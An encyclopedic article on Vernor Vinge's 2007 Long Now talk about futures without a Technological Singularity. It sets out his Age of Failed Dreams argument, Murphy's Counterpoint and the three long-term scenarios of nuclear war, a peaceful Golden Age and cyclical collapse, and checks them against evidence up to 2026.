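# Vernor Vinge's scenarios for a future without the Singularity

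## The Singularity and Vinge's reasons for imagining its absence

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician and science fiction writer who popularised the idea of a Technological Singularity, the creation of minds that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect, after which nobody can foresee events. In a public talk in San Francisco on 15 February 2007, he imagined that the Singularity never happens, offered a reason why it might not, and sketched three courses that human history could then take over thousands of years. He still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

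Vinge taught at San Diego State University until 2000, when, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he retired to write full-time. He died of Parkinson's disease at 79, and the obituary in the science fiction trade magazine Locus, *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), mentions the Singularity before his novels. His own *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine Omni as his first attempt at the subject in print. He turned the idea into a mystery in stories of the mid-1980s, in which characters whom a device has cut off from time return to an Earth without people. They work out that just before the disappearance, innovations that once took years were arriving in months and then in days.

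### What Vinge meant by the Singularity

Vinge made his main case in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Enthusiasts for artificial intelligence (AI) had already spent three decades promising such things "in thirty years", so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

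Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman themselves. Biologists might also improve the human intellect directly. All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his predicted dates mostly on how steadily hardware had improved over the preceding decades.

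Vinge expected such a sharp break because of the speed at which smarter minds could solve problems. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Vinge argued that minds able to run those experiments much faster would leave humans as far behind as humans left the animals, and would design still more intelligent minds in less time. This last idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and would therefore be the last invention people need to make.

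Vinge did not believe that governments could prevent the Singularity. Each advance in automation, he argued, brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He concluded that if the Singularity can happen, it will. It could then be avoided only if the technology fails or a disaster comes first. He based his 2007 talk on the first possibility.

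In slides for a talk to USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Vinge (2005) explained that he had two analogies in mind when he used the word "singularity". One was the mathematical idea of a place where the rules change profoundly, and the other was the idea from physics that what lies beyond is harder to know or predict. The word has caused some confusion because in mathematics it often marks a place where a quantity becomes infinite, which Vinge did not mean. He thought the Singularity required a superhuman mind, not just fast technical progress. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs by the 1950s, but Vinge thought that von Neumann was still describing ordinary progress. Without the superhuman mind, Vinge wrote in the 1993 essay, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

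In the slides for his 2007 San Francisco talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge defined the Singularity in one sentence. He wrote that people may fairly soon "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. The words "or become" allow for the biological and human-computer routes. He added that events after that point are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

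### One scenario among several

Vinge's 1993 essay already says that maybe the Singularity "won't happen at all", and briefly describes a world in which hardware stops improving and nothing ever wakes up. The announcement of his 2007 talk, reproduced in Portigal's blog post *Vinge Binge*, nevertheless promised that he would challenge his own idea "for the first time".

Vinge went much further in 1998, in a debate organised by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to criticise the concept. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open debate followed on an email list from 6 to 20 September. One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, treated the Singularity as one possible scenario. Vinge replied that he liked to see it that way too, though he considered it one of the more likely ones. The novelist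 David Brin offered three futures: some form of singularity, self-destruction, or a retreat into a more traditional society. Vinge found self-destruction quite plausible and feared that the 1990s would be only a short pause before weapons of mass destruction spread widely. He expected that in the traditional future, civilisations would fall along the way. Two of the three futures in his 2007 talk are already recognisable in this exchange.

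In the same replies, he proposed an exercise in which the writer pretends that it is 2050 and no Singularity has occurred, and explains in an essay why this was obvious all along. His own answer was Murphy's Counterpoint, a half-serious rule about the limits of software. He also mentioned that characters in his fiction look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams". The 2007 talk largely carries out this exercise.

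Through all this, Vinge held to a claim in two parts. Superhuman intelligence is a plausible result if technical progress continues for another few years, and its existence would bring kinds of progress that people find harder to understand than any in the past. He called everything else speculation that often led to conflicting scenarios. In a message to the email list, Hanson (1998, *Singularity*) complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come once superhumans exist, and would not defend his opinions on how soon or how fast. The complaint was fair, because the two-part claim gives no firm date or speed and so very little could refute it. The 1993 essay, with its window from 2005 to 2030, was much easier to refute.

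Vinge's defence would be that he was doing scenario planning, a method he set out in the USENIX slides under the heading "Defending against Futurology Foolishness". He advised against believing any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated, or any single grand projection. Instead, he recommended working out a variety of credible scenarios and looking for signs that one or another is coming true, in order to take the opportunities that appear and, where a future is bad enough, perhaps prevent it. He admitted that this does not cover every possible surprise, and hoped only that someone with several scenarios can adapt better than someone who has relied on one.

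Vinge's scenarios are more than storytelling because people can watch for signs of the Singularity without knowing in advance which scenario is true. In 1998 he named persistent technological unemployment as a sign that it was approaching, provided that jobs were disappearing and not just moving to new sectors. Another sign would be that the most effective research groups no longer ran short of scientists and engineers. Vinge also warned against a habit of mind that he noticed in himself. When Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, Vinge admitted that he wanted to agree, but noted that many successful ideologies have paired those two claims, whether or not they were true.

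Vinge did not always follow these rules himself. His 1993 dates rest largely on an extrapolated hardware trend, which is the first thing he told the USENIX audience to distrust.

### The problem of a talk about the long term

Vinge gave the 2007 talk at the Cowell Theater in Fort Mason, as part of the Long Now Foundation's Seminars About Long-term Thinking. The foundation, a San Francisco organisation that encourages people to think in terms of thousands of years, had worried about the Singularity since at least 1999, when Stewart Brand, one of its founders, devoted a chapter of a book to it, *The Singularity (chapter 4 from Clock of the Long Now)*. Brand worried that the prospect of the Singularity changes behaviour whether or not it ever occurs. People who expect an unknowable future a few decades off stop planning for it and come to see haste as a virtue rather than a vice. Bruce Sterling,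 another science fiction writer, attacked the idea in the same seminar series in June 2004. In *The Singularity*, Sterling (2004) called it an "end-of-history notion" that depended on leaving "intelligence" undefined, and joked that a glut of technical riches never properly absorbed was a great description of the present.

If nobody can imagine events after the Singularity, then long-term thinking is impractical in any future that contains one. Vinge conceded in the slides that this follows almost by definition, so he turned to futures without a Singularity. If it fails to happen, he argued, planning beyond the next fifty years could have great practical importance.

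This argument works even for someone who has little doubt that the Singularity will come. Suppose the Singularity has probability *p*, and a plan for the year 2300 has value *V* if it never comes and no value if it does. The plan is then worth (1 − *p*)*V*, which can be large even when *p* is well above one half. The formula is not Vinge's, but it shows why a believer could give such a talk without contradiction.

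The weak point is the assumption that plans have no value if the Singularity does come, which Vinge himself had given reasons to reject. In 1993 he compared humanity to someone about to set off an avalanche, who cannot stop it once it starts but can choose the initial conditions and so make some outcomes less hostile than others. In 1998 Hanson objected that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept capable people from thinking past a certain point, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it that way. Vinge kept the intuition but conceded that he found a more level-headed picture of superhuman minds increasingly plausible. He added that if the change came slowly, over years (a "soft take-off"), speculating about such minds would be a matter of life and death.

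The claim that long-term thinking becomes impractical holds much better for detailed forecasts of life after the Singularity than for preparation beforehand. Vinge drew roughly this distinction in an interview with Education Futures, *The Singularity and Schools*, where he advises concentrating on the years leading up to the Singularity rather than worrying about education after it. The 2007 talk does not depend on the claim being true of preparation too, because futures without a Singularity are worth planning for even if futures with one are as well.

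Vinge made two further assumptions. The first was that nobody ever invents faster-than-light travel, so any spread to other stars is slow. The second was that he would try to stay with futures people might survive. For the rest, he referred listeners to *Our Final Hour*, a book on catastrophic risks by the astronomer Martin Rees. One of his three futures nevertheless ends in nuclear war. He acknowledged this lapse in the slides, saying he wanted to stress that such dangers are "still out there".

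### How the scenarios fit together

Four names appear in the talk, and it is easy to take them for four alternative futures. They are not. The first, the Age of Failed Dreams, is the starting condition that the others share. It is Vinge's name for the early years of a world in which software never makes good use of better hardware and strong AI, meaning machines with minds equal to ours, never arrives. He then asks what the prospects would be for a long human era "coming out of" that age, and gives three possibilities:

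- A Return to MADness, in which states go back to massed nuclear confrontation and it ends in war;
- The Golden Age, in which a smaller, peaceful and prosperous humanity lasts for thousands of years; and
- The Wheel of Time, in which disasters and recoveries follow one another.

Brand's summary of the talk (2007) has the same arrangement, with the Age of Failed Dreams as the "overall" condition and the other three as "sub-scenarios". Part of the confusion may come from Vinge's USENIX talk two years earlier, which did present four scenarios side by side, including the Singularity.

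On Vinge's account, the Age of Failed Dreams comes before The Golden Age, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two is likelier. The three later futures are alternatives only to one another, and only if the Singularity has already failed to happen. The first of the three could begin before the Age of Failed Dreams ends, because Vinge also listed a return to nuclear confrontation among the dangers of the early years.

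### Two records of the talk

Vinge's slides and Brand's summary mostly agree, but they differ on two questions of likelihood, so readers who rely on only one can get different ideas of what Vinge believed.

Vinge calls the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future" in a note in his slides, addressed to people who come across the talk out of context. Brand reports him as saying that a Singularity in the next few decades is the most likely outcome, leaving out "non-catastrophic". The omission changes the claim, because someone who gives catastrophe a 50 per cent chance, the Singularity 30 and everything else 20 could accept the first statement but not the second.

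The slides are the better guide to Vinge's considered view, because the wording is his own and matches the USENIX slides, where he had called the Singularity the most likely "of the non-disasters". He may well have sounded surer when he spoke. In MetaFilter's *Cyberspace the Singularity Belief Circles oh my* (2007), a commenter who had heard the recording was struck by his "utter conviction" that the Singularity would happen. He did not abandon the idea afterwards. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity* reports that in a 2008 article he described five routes to a Singularity, any of which he thought could succeed by 2030.

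Brand's summary also gives AI a larger role than Vinge's slides do. AIs drive the transformation in the summary, whereas in the slides people might equally become the superhuman creatures themselves. According to the summary, Vinge also made some remarks that aren't in the slides. He doubted that AIs would exterminate humanity, and suggested that they would keep people as a backup, a kind of intelligence that can work without massive connectivity. When Brand asked how long AIs would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, Vinge said, "About four hours."

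The other disagreement is over how Vinge ranked the three futures. According to Brand, Vinge thought The Wheel of Time, the future of repeated collapse, was the most probable. In the slides he twice calls it much more plausible than The Golden Age, the future of lasting peace, but he never compares it with A Return to MADness, and elsewhere he describes a return to nuclear confrontation as "very plausible". He may have given the full ranking aloud, but the written evidence only supports ranking The Wheel of Time above The Golden Age.

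## The Age of Failed Dreams: how the Singularity could fail

In the Age of Failed Dreams, people never work out how to "do the software", and eventually hardware stops improving too. Vinge presented this in 2007 as a list of symptoms. As an argument, it has five steps:

1. People go on writing software by the ordinary methods of engineering, and projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly.
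2. Buyers lose interest in more advanced hardware, because nobody can use it properly.
3. Manufacturers slow down their plans for improvement. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, fails even though physics may allow further progress.
4. Basic research on materials stagnates, partly because researchers no longer get new generations of computers to work with.
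5. Strong AI never arrives. Neither do technologies that would need something like it, such as general assemblers, which are imagined machines that build things molecule by molecule.

Life in such a world could be comfortable. Vinge expected simple, regular structures such as data storage to keep improving the longest, which would give people superb audio-visual entertainment and huge databases that no software could properly exploit. He joked that in 2040 nerds in old-folks' homes would wander around asking where the Singularity was.

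### Do failed projects reduce demand for hardware?

Failures like those in step 1 had already happened by 2007. According to Brand, Vinge had in mind billion-dollar systems at the FBI, the US tax authority and air traffic control that never ran. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Software Fails* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration began looking into a replacement for its old air traffic control system in 1981. By the time it gave up in 1994, the predicted cost had tripled and the agency had spent more than $2.6 billion. Governments still have this problem. In IRPP's *Ending the IT Megaproject Curse* (2026), Sean Boots writes that massive Canadian federal technology projects "routinely fail".

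It is much less clear that such failures put buyers off. Nielsen (2025), in *How IT Managers Fail Software Projects*, quotes the risk analyst Robert Charette, who found that worldwide IT spending grew after 2005 from $1.7 trillion to $5.6 trillion in constant dollars, while software success rates barely improved. These totals include staff and services as well as hardware, so they do not directly measure demand for faster chips, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that failure drives customers away.

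One reason is that a department that abandons a new payroll system still needs computers, and most buyers of computers have no such project to abandon. Bad software can even increase demand, because people with slow programs have a good reason to buy faster machines. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, described a "reverse Moore's Law" by which software grows slower and more bloated as processors improve, until it uses up all available resources. Boots's remedy for failed megaprojects, capping their budgets and breaking them into smaller projects, would not much affect how many computers the government buys.

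Step 2 therefore requires more than frequent failure. Faster hardware would have to be nearly useless to almost everyone, because one large group of customers who could use it might be enough to pay for the next generation of chips.

The later steps have problems too. Computing performance did become harder to improve in the 2000s, but for a physical reason. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that power consumption had begun to limit it, and that further growth would have to come from software that divides its work among many processors. For a time, the value of new hardware did depend on whether programmers could learn to use it, much as Vinge had imagined. But neural networks turned out to suit this hardware very well, because training them consists largely of similar calculations that can run at the same time.

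A halt in chip progress would not take away the computers that materials laboratories already have, and materials scientists also work for makers of batteries, aircraft and many other products. Vinge had also once given a reason to expect hardware to get past local obstacles. *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) recounts a 1995 talk in which Vinge said that long technological trends usually combine many individual technologies, and that as each one levels off, another takes over. By that reasoning, the Age of Failed Dreams would last only if no replacement came along.

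The word "never" in step 5 is the hardest to justify. If hardware stopped improving tomorrow, people could keep experimenting with existing machines for centuries, and one good idea about software might end the Age of Failed Dreams. Permanent failure requires either a lasting limit on what software can do or hardware that stops improving before it is powerful enough for a mind. Vinge had considered both possibilities before 2007.

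### How the idea developed

Vinge's first version, in his 1993 essay (also posted online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*), was about hardware. He described a 1992 workshop where most participants thought that computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the hardware of the day might have been ten billion times too weak. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvements. Demand plays no part in this version.

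By 1998, Vinge thought software was the more likely barrier. In the 2050 exercise from his replies to Hanson's critics, he imagined the Y2K problem, the fear that old programs would misread the year 2000, as the first famous case in a long series of system failures. He expected attempts to coordinate many computers to be "nibbled to death by rats".

His novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) shows what living with such a limit might be like. Its human characters are interstellar traders and their rivals, who travel slower than light. In Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet* (1999), he described the setting as a universe in which "Very large software problems can't be solved", and said most people probably believed they already lived in it. The novelist Jo Walton, in *A Finite Future* (2011), notes that the characters have no AI or automatic translation, and call the things they can't have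 "Failed Dreams". Most of them don't mind, and want to make a profit, fall in love and have children.

The traders' ships run on code accumulated over thousands of years, and they value "programmer-archaeologists" who can find an old program and adapt it. Nobody starts again because a thousand people would need about a century to rewrite the ship's systems, and the result would have its own inconsistencies, according to a passage reproduced in *Software archeology in a mature programming environment* (akkartik, 2014). The engineer John Mashey wrote in *Languages, Levels, Libraries, and Longevity* (2004) that this "rings all too true". In a review quoted in the email thread *Re: Review of Vinge's Deepness in the Sky* (1999), Hanson found the limits on software plausible enough to explain the lack of AI, but thought the lack of progress in physics more arbitrary.

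The novel is not much help in judging the 2007 argument, however, because it belongs to a series in which physical law prevents advanced AI in our part of the galaxy, though the characters do not know this. In a world with ordinary physics, the Singularity would have to fail for some other reason.

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, placed the idea among four futures:

- **The Machines Stop.** Exponential growth in hardware ends in collapse. Vinge doubted that software alone could cause this, because different systems run different programs. He worried more about semiconductors, which are everywhere and often alike, so that one threat, such as an electromagnetic pulse, could disable a great many at once.
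- **Legacy Software Forever.** Growth levels off, either because hardware engineers run out of ideas or because programmers cannot manage complexity beyond a certain point.
- **The Technological Singularity.** Growth continues for long enough to produce humanity's successors.
- **Ubiquitous Law Enforcement.** Hardware improves for at least a few more years, and "spectacular (and malignant)" advances in software make it possible to enforce the law everywhere.

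Legacy Software Forever is an earlier name for the Age of Failed Dreams. Programmers would have to choose between digging through old code and rewriting what already exists. In the April version, hardware levels off because poor software holds back research in physics and materials, not because demand falls. By September, Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, had added "Hardware demand not keeping up with Moore's Law" to the symptoms. This claim about demand is the most doubtful step in the argument, and someone who rejects it can still accept the 1993 version, in which hardware stalls because human designers can no longer cope.

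### Murphy's Counterpoint in numbers

Vinge called his rule "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It holds that the greatest effectiveness a software system can reach rises in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware, meaning speed, bandwidth and memory. If *E* is the effectiveness of the software, *H* that of the hardware and *k* a constant, then

*E* = *k* log₂(*H*).

Each doubling of the hardware adds the same amount, *k*, to the software. Raising *H* from 2²⁰ to 2⁴⁰, roughly a millionfold increase, only doubles *E*:

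| Hardware (*H*) | Software (*E*) | Improvement from the next doubling of *H* |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ | 20*k* | 5% |
| 2⁴⁰ | 40*k* | 2.5% |
| 2⁶⁰ | 60*k* | 1.7% |

These returns are poor, but *E* still rises by *k* every two years if hardware keeps doubling at that rate, and the formula sets no upper limit. If a human-level mind required an *E* of 60*k*, engineers who had reached 40*k* would get there in another forty years. The Counterpoint can therefore rule out strong AI only if something else, such as a loss of demand, stops the hardware from improving. The last column of the table suggests how poor returns might reduce demand, since customers may not want to pay for a new generation of machines that improves their software by 2 per cent.

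Frederick Brooks had made a related argument in *No Silver Bullet*, an essay on software engineering. He expected no invention to do for software what transistors had done for hardware, and added that hardware had improved unusually fast, rather than software unusually slowly. Brooks was writing about how productively people can build reliable programs, whereas Vinge's rule limits what the finished program can do.

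Vinge did not claim that the Counterpoint was true. He called his own wording "a bungle" because it gives no hint of how to measure the effectiveness of software, and the choice of measure matters a great deal for modern AI. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the computing power used to train it efficiently. On that formula, a 2²⁰-fold increase in computing power only halves the error, which is about as discouraging as anything in the table. Yet as developers moved along this curve, their models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing working programs. So although prediction error has improved about as slowly as Vinge feared, what people can do with AI has improved much faster, and that determines whether anyone buys more hardware.

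### Edelson's law

Vinge saw a possible consolation in a slower world. He credited the idea to Steve Edelson and admitted that he might have muddled it. In the version he gave at USENIX, if knowledge grows exponentially, so does the number of inventions that people could make but don't. In 2007 he applied the idea to "important insights" instead, which he said people miss because merely human minds cannot keep up with the speed of technological progress.

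An invented example shows how the law works. Suppose existing knowledge makes 1,000 insights possible, this number doubles every ten years, and researchers make 100 insights a year. After fifty years, 32,000 insights are possible and researchers have made 5,000 of them, leaving a backlog of 27,000. If no new insights became possible after that, the same researchers would need 270 years to catch up.

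Vinge thought slower progress might be comforting because it would give people time to catch up. He expected them to catch up only partly, since biologists would probably go on filling their databases faster than anyone could analyse them. He was sarcastic ("Yeah, right") about his other suggestion, that programmers would finally have time to redo a century of bad software cleanly.

Edelson's law makes it harder to believe that the Age of Failed Dreams would be permanent. A society with a huge number of insights still to be made could keep making discoveries long after its hardware stopped improving, and some of those discoveries might be about how to write software.

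### Vinge's symptom test in late 2026

Vinge recognised in 1998 that failed projects are a poor guide to which future is coming, because some will happen even on the way to a Singularity. He suggested watching how people build large systems. If they still thought of the work as "software engineering" and still used deterministic methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they began to get results from very powerful hardware with non-deterministic, "biological" methods, the Singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. He thought people would accept these systems' unpredictability even where lives were at stake, since they had long relied on animals.

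At USENIX, Vinge expected engineering to survive for projects with a clear specification, and mathematical proof for a few tightly constrained ones. He also expected "Mongo Projects", very large systems that customers badly want and cannot fully specify, though they are sure they will recognise success. Programming these might resemble evolution, embryology or teaching. He warned that they would waste enormous computing resources, and that the source of the waste would be hard to find.

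This is a good description of how companies now build their strongest AI systems. Engineers choose a neural network's structure and training method, but the network acquires its abilities from data and practice, and nobody writes down the rules it follows. The timing was also good, as neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins in 2012, fourteen years after Vinge proposed the test. The evidence on whether systems are trained or specified clearly favours the Singularity side.

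Models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, under human direction, so people are no longer the only ones who create software. But the models write mostly ordinary, deterministic code, and banks and governments still depend on decades of such code. Vinge's picture of programmers searching through old layers of software remains accurate for much of the world, even though AI has progressed rapidly.

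Demand for chips has risen, the opposite of what Vinge described. Chen (2026), in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*, reports worldwide sales of $517.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about two and a half times the $208.4 billion reported for the same quarter a year earlier in SIA's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 15.8% from Q2 to Q3* (2025). Sales for 2026 had passed $1 trillion by the end of August, according to Evertiq's *Global chip sales top $1 trillion in first eight months of 2026* (2026).

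Part of this growth comes from higher prices. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *刷新历史纪录！全球芯片Q3销售额破3.47万亿元* (2026), attributes the boom mainly to the building of data centres for AI. It cites Goldman Sachs estimates that the supply of the main kinds of memory chip falls 4 to 5 per cent short of demand, the widest gaps since 2011. Vinge expected plenty of storage and no software able to exploit it, but in 2026 AI software uses so much memory that manufacturers cannot keep up.

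Manufacturers are also still investing. SEMI (2026), an industry association, found that billings for chip-making equipment rose 45 per cent in the year to the third quarter. Equipment orders show that companies want to make more chips, not necessarily better ones, but firms that expected demand to fade would be unlikely to order so much.

So far, this evidence counts heavily against the mechanism Vinge proposed. Large projects kept failing, as he expected, but demand for hardware rose anyway. This does not show that a Singularity will follow. Power supplies or physics could still limit hardware, trained systems could stop improving before they surpass humans in every respect, and customers could decide that AI isn't worth the money. *Fewer than 25% of enterprises have scaled AI successfully* (Gross, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the research firm Gartner, and Vinge's scenario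 also begins with a low success rate and rising spending. Record chip sales reflect what buyers expect from AI, and they could still be wrong.

### AI winters and deliberate halts

If spending on AI collapsed, people would probably call it an AI winter, the usual name for a period when disappointed funders abandon the field. Two well-known AI winters began in the 1970s and the late 1980s. Chips kept improving during both because customers wanted them for other purposes, and this helped AI recover. In the Age of Failed Dreams, chips stop improving too, so researchers who return to an old idea have no better machines to try it on. In the first few years, it could be hard to tell this scenario from an AI winter. The best clue would be whether hardware kept improving after the money for AI had gone.

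A deliberate halt also differs from the Age of Failed Dreams because it leaves the technology within reach, so governments that ban AI research must keep enforcing the ban for as long as they want it to hold. Vinge had argued since 1993 that such bans would fail, and this scenario does not rely on one. Companies and armies are free to try to build superhuman machines, but they keep failing.

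## Three long futures and Vinge's proposals for surviving them

Vinge drew his three futures on a diagram with no time axis. The horizontal axis shows population, and the vertical axis shows technology. Brand describes the vertical measure as power "in maximum discrete sources", meaning the output of the largest single source that people control. Both axes are logarithmic. Vinge wanted to show tens of thousands of years before and after the present at once, as a single "long now".

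According to Brand, the curve begins at the lower left with human muscle, at 0.3 kilowatts and fewer than 100,000 people. It reaches one megawatt and a billion people with the steam engine, then climbs to the 13-gigawatt power plants of 2007. Population grows about 10,000 times before the steam engine and less than sevenfold after it, while power grows thousands of times in each stretch, so the curve turns steeply upwards after steam. The diagram has no time axis, so it doesn't show that nearly all of human history lies on the first stretch and only about two centuries on the second.

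The logarithmic scale also makes past disasters look small. A plague that killed a quarter of humanity would move the line left by less than 3 per cent of the distance it has covered since the start. Vinge said the Black Death makes "barely a nick". He suggested that humans might really be this steady, or that we might not have seen the whole story yet. A large move right, towards overpopulation, or up, towards greater destructive power, would probably be disastrous for civilisation.

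### A Return to MADness

This future begins with environmental stress, which a Singularity might have cured, according to Brand's summary. In Reason's interview *Superhuman Imagination*, Vinge gave climate and fresh water as examples. States under this pressure return to mutually assured destruction (MAD), in which each deters the others by being able to destroy them even after being attacked. One "bad afternoon" they fire their weapons. The line on the diagram runs left across the top, because most people die while technology is still at its height. The survivors fall back to the Stone Age and gradually die out.

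Vinge called the years from 1970 to 1990 a "narrow passage", when states might have used tens of thousands of warheads within days, perhaps without any conscious political decision. In *MADness*, Vinge (2013) attributed humanity's survival more to luck than to wisdom. Political tensions can build for years, as they did before the First World War, but automated weapons systems act faster than anyone can think. He found MAD more frightening than terrorism because hundreds of thousands of talented people in the richest societies work on it.

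His dates fit the size of the arsenals. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, compared with 12,187 at the start of 2026. A war now would probably involve far fewer weapons than the one Vinge imagined. But MAD never fully ended. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that states keep 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert. It also expects the world total to start rising again, as Russia and the United States dismantle old warheads more slowly and states deploy new ones faster.

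China now has about 620 nuclear warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. This makes Vinge's 2013 question about "n-way MADness", or mutually assured destruction among more than two sides, more pressing. New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to its central limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump, Putin and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they have not begun arms negotiations.

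Vinge expected a full return to MAD planning to be visible to the public, and much of this is happening in the open. There is less support for the cause he gave, environmental stress. SIPRI's director blames new weapons technology, the breakdown of arms control and geopolitical tension, among other factors, and does not single out the environment.

The extinction that follows the war is harder to defend than the war itself. Vinge said the "bad afternoon" would be familiar to anyone who remembered Jonathan Schell's book *The Fate of the Earth* and the 1983 TTAPS study, which warned of a nuclear winter. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities rises above the weather, blocks sunlight for years and ruins harvests. Vinge was sceptical of both works, though he thought the effects of an all-out nuclear war were very uncertain.

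Scientists still disagree about whether a nuclear war would cause severe cooling. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) notes that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than states now have. Its own largest scenario uses 2,000. According to Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), most studies agree that cooling would be severe if enough soot rose high enough, but not on whether it would. University scientists generally think it likely, while those at the American nuclear weapons laboratories generally don't. Even severe cooling and famine would not necessarily kill everyone, so Vinge's ending needs another reason why the survivors never recover.

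### The Golden Age

Vinge offered The Golden Age to balance the pessimism of the first scenario. The line wiggles to the left as population falls peacefully, to around 3 billion in Brand's summary, and everyone reaches a high standard of living. Population and power then both rise somewhat over many thousands of years. Vinge supposed that people would eventually decide that a large happy population is better than a small one, though he admitted they could argue the reverse.

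Vinge was hopeful because people change quickly, sometimes within a generation, when they have hope, information and communication. Brand reports that education is the "magic ingredient" and that Vinge already saw the right kind of tolerance and wise self-interest in Wikipedia. The internet would support such change even if it never led to a Singularity.

Vinge compared this future to the one in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), by the molecular biologist Gunther Stent. Stent argued that progress brings itself to an end, because security and affluence weaken people's ambition while the sciences run out of fundamental problems and the arts run out of rules to break. He thought his own field had already solved its main problems. Within a few years, biologists had learned to cut and recombine DNA, which opened up much new work.

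Vinge's version is less exposed to this kind of surprise. In his Golden Age, people would still have thousands of years of work to do on the backlog of missed insights described by Edelson's law. He also expected humanity to eventually become something greater, even without a Singularity.

The fall in population now looks much more likely than it did in 2007. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). If women then averaged 1.5 children and a generation lasted thirty years, the population would fall from 9 billion to 3 billion in roughly a century.

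It is less clear that the population would stop falling at 3 billion, because birth rates would have to rise again to replacement level, about two children per woman. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found fertility still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of lasting stabilisation in any of them. This decline is unplanned, whereas Vinge assumed that people would choose the size of their population.

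Vinge's main policy proposal for this future was research on prolongevity, the lengthening of healthy, youthful life. He thought it would help in most of the other futures too. People who expect to be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to care about the year 2500, and eventually some of them would remember the distant past. Vinge compared this to the advantage the earliest humans may have had from tribe members aged 35 to 65. He rejected the objection that old people would deaden society, because it assumes they would be frail.

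In a 2012 Wired interview, reposted in *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (arclein, 2012), Vinge said that people could probably live for a thousand years even without a Singularity, and that this would do society a lot of good. He was much less sure about living for 100,000 years, when a human mind might run out of variety and turn into a "repeating tape loop".

Youthful old people could still cause a problem that Vinge doesn't discuss, because a healthy ruler or owner who lives for centuries can hold on to power that long. Longer lives also make it harder to keep the population small. The size of a steady population equals the number of births each year multiplied by the average lifespan. A steady population of 3 billion would have about 37 million babies a year with lifespans of 80 years, but could have only 3 million with lifespans of 1,000 years, fewer than are born in the United States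 today. Vinge listed the long-term effects of having many young old people among the things nobody knows.

In an interview with Prometheus (1999), he had also wondered whether a pleasant society could go on indefinitely if technology levelled off and its people had nowhere else to go. His example was a civilisation in *A Deepness in the Sky* that has high levels of education, the magic ingredient of The Golden Age, and has studied societies like its own for thousands of years. It runs everything more and more efficiently until it has no slack left, so a small breakdown can spread. Meanwhile, interest groups gradually win special rules for themselves. Despite its education, the civilisation falls without a war or a natural disaster, and its people partly understand why.

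### The Wheel of Time

In the third future, civilisation eventually collapses or falters, however well people plan, because nature is changeable and human technology is destructive. It then recovers and falls again, a pattern that Nick Bostrom calls recurrent collapse and that appears as loops on the diagram. Vinge asked how much population and technology civilisation would lose in these cycles, and how long the cycles would last. He answered that we know almost nothing about this, except that the worst disaster could kill everyone.

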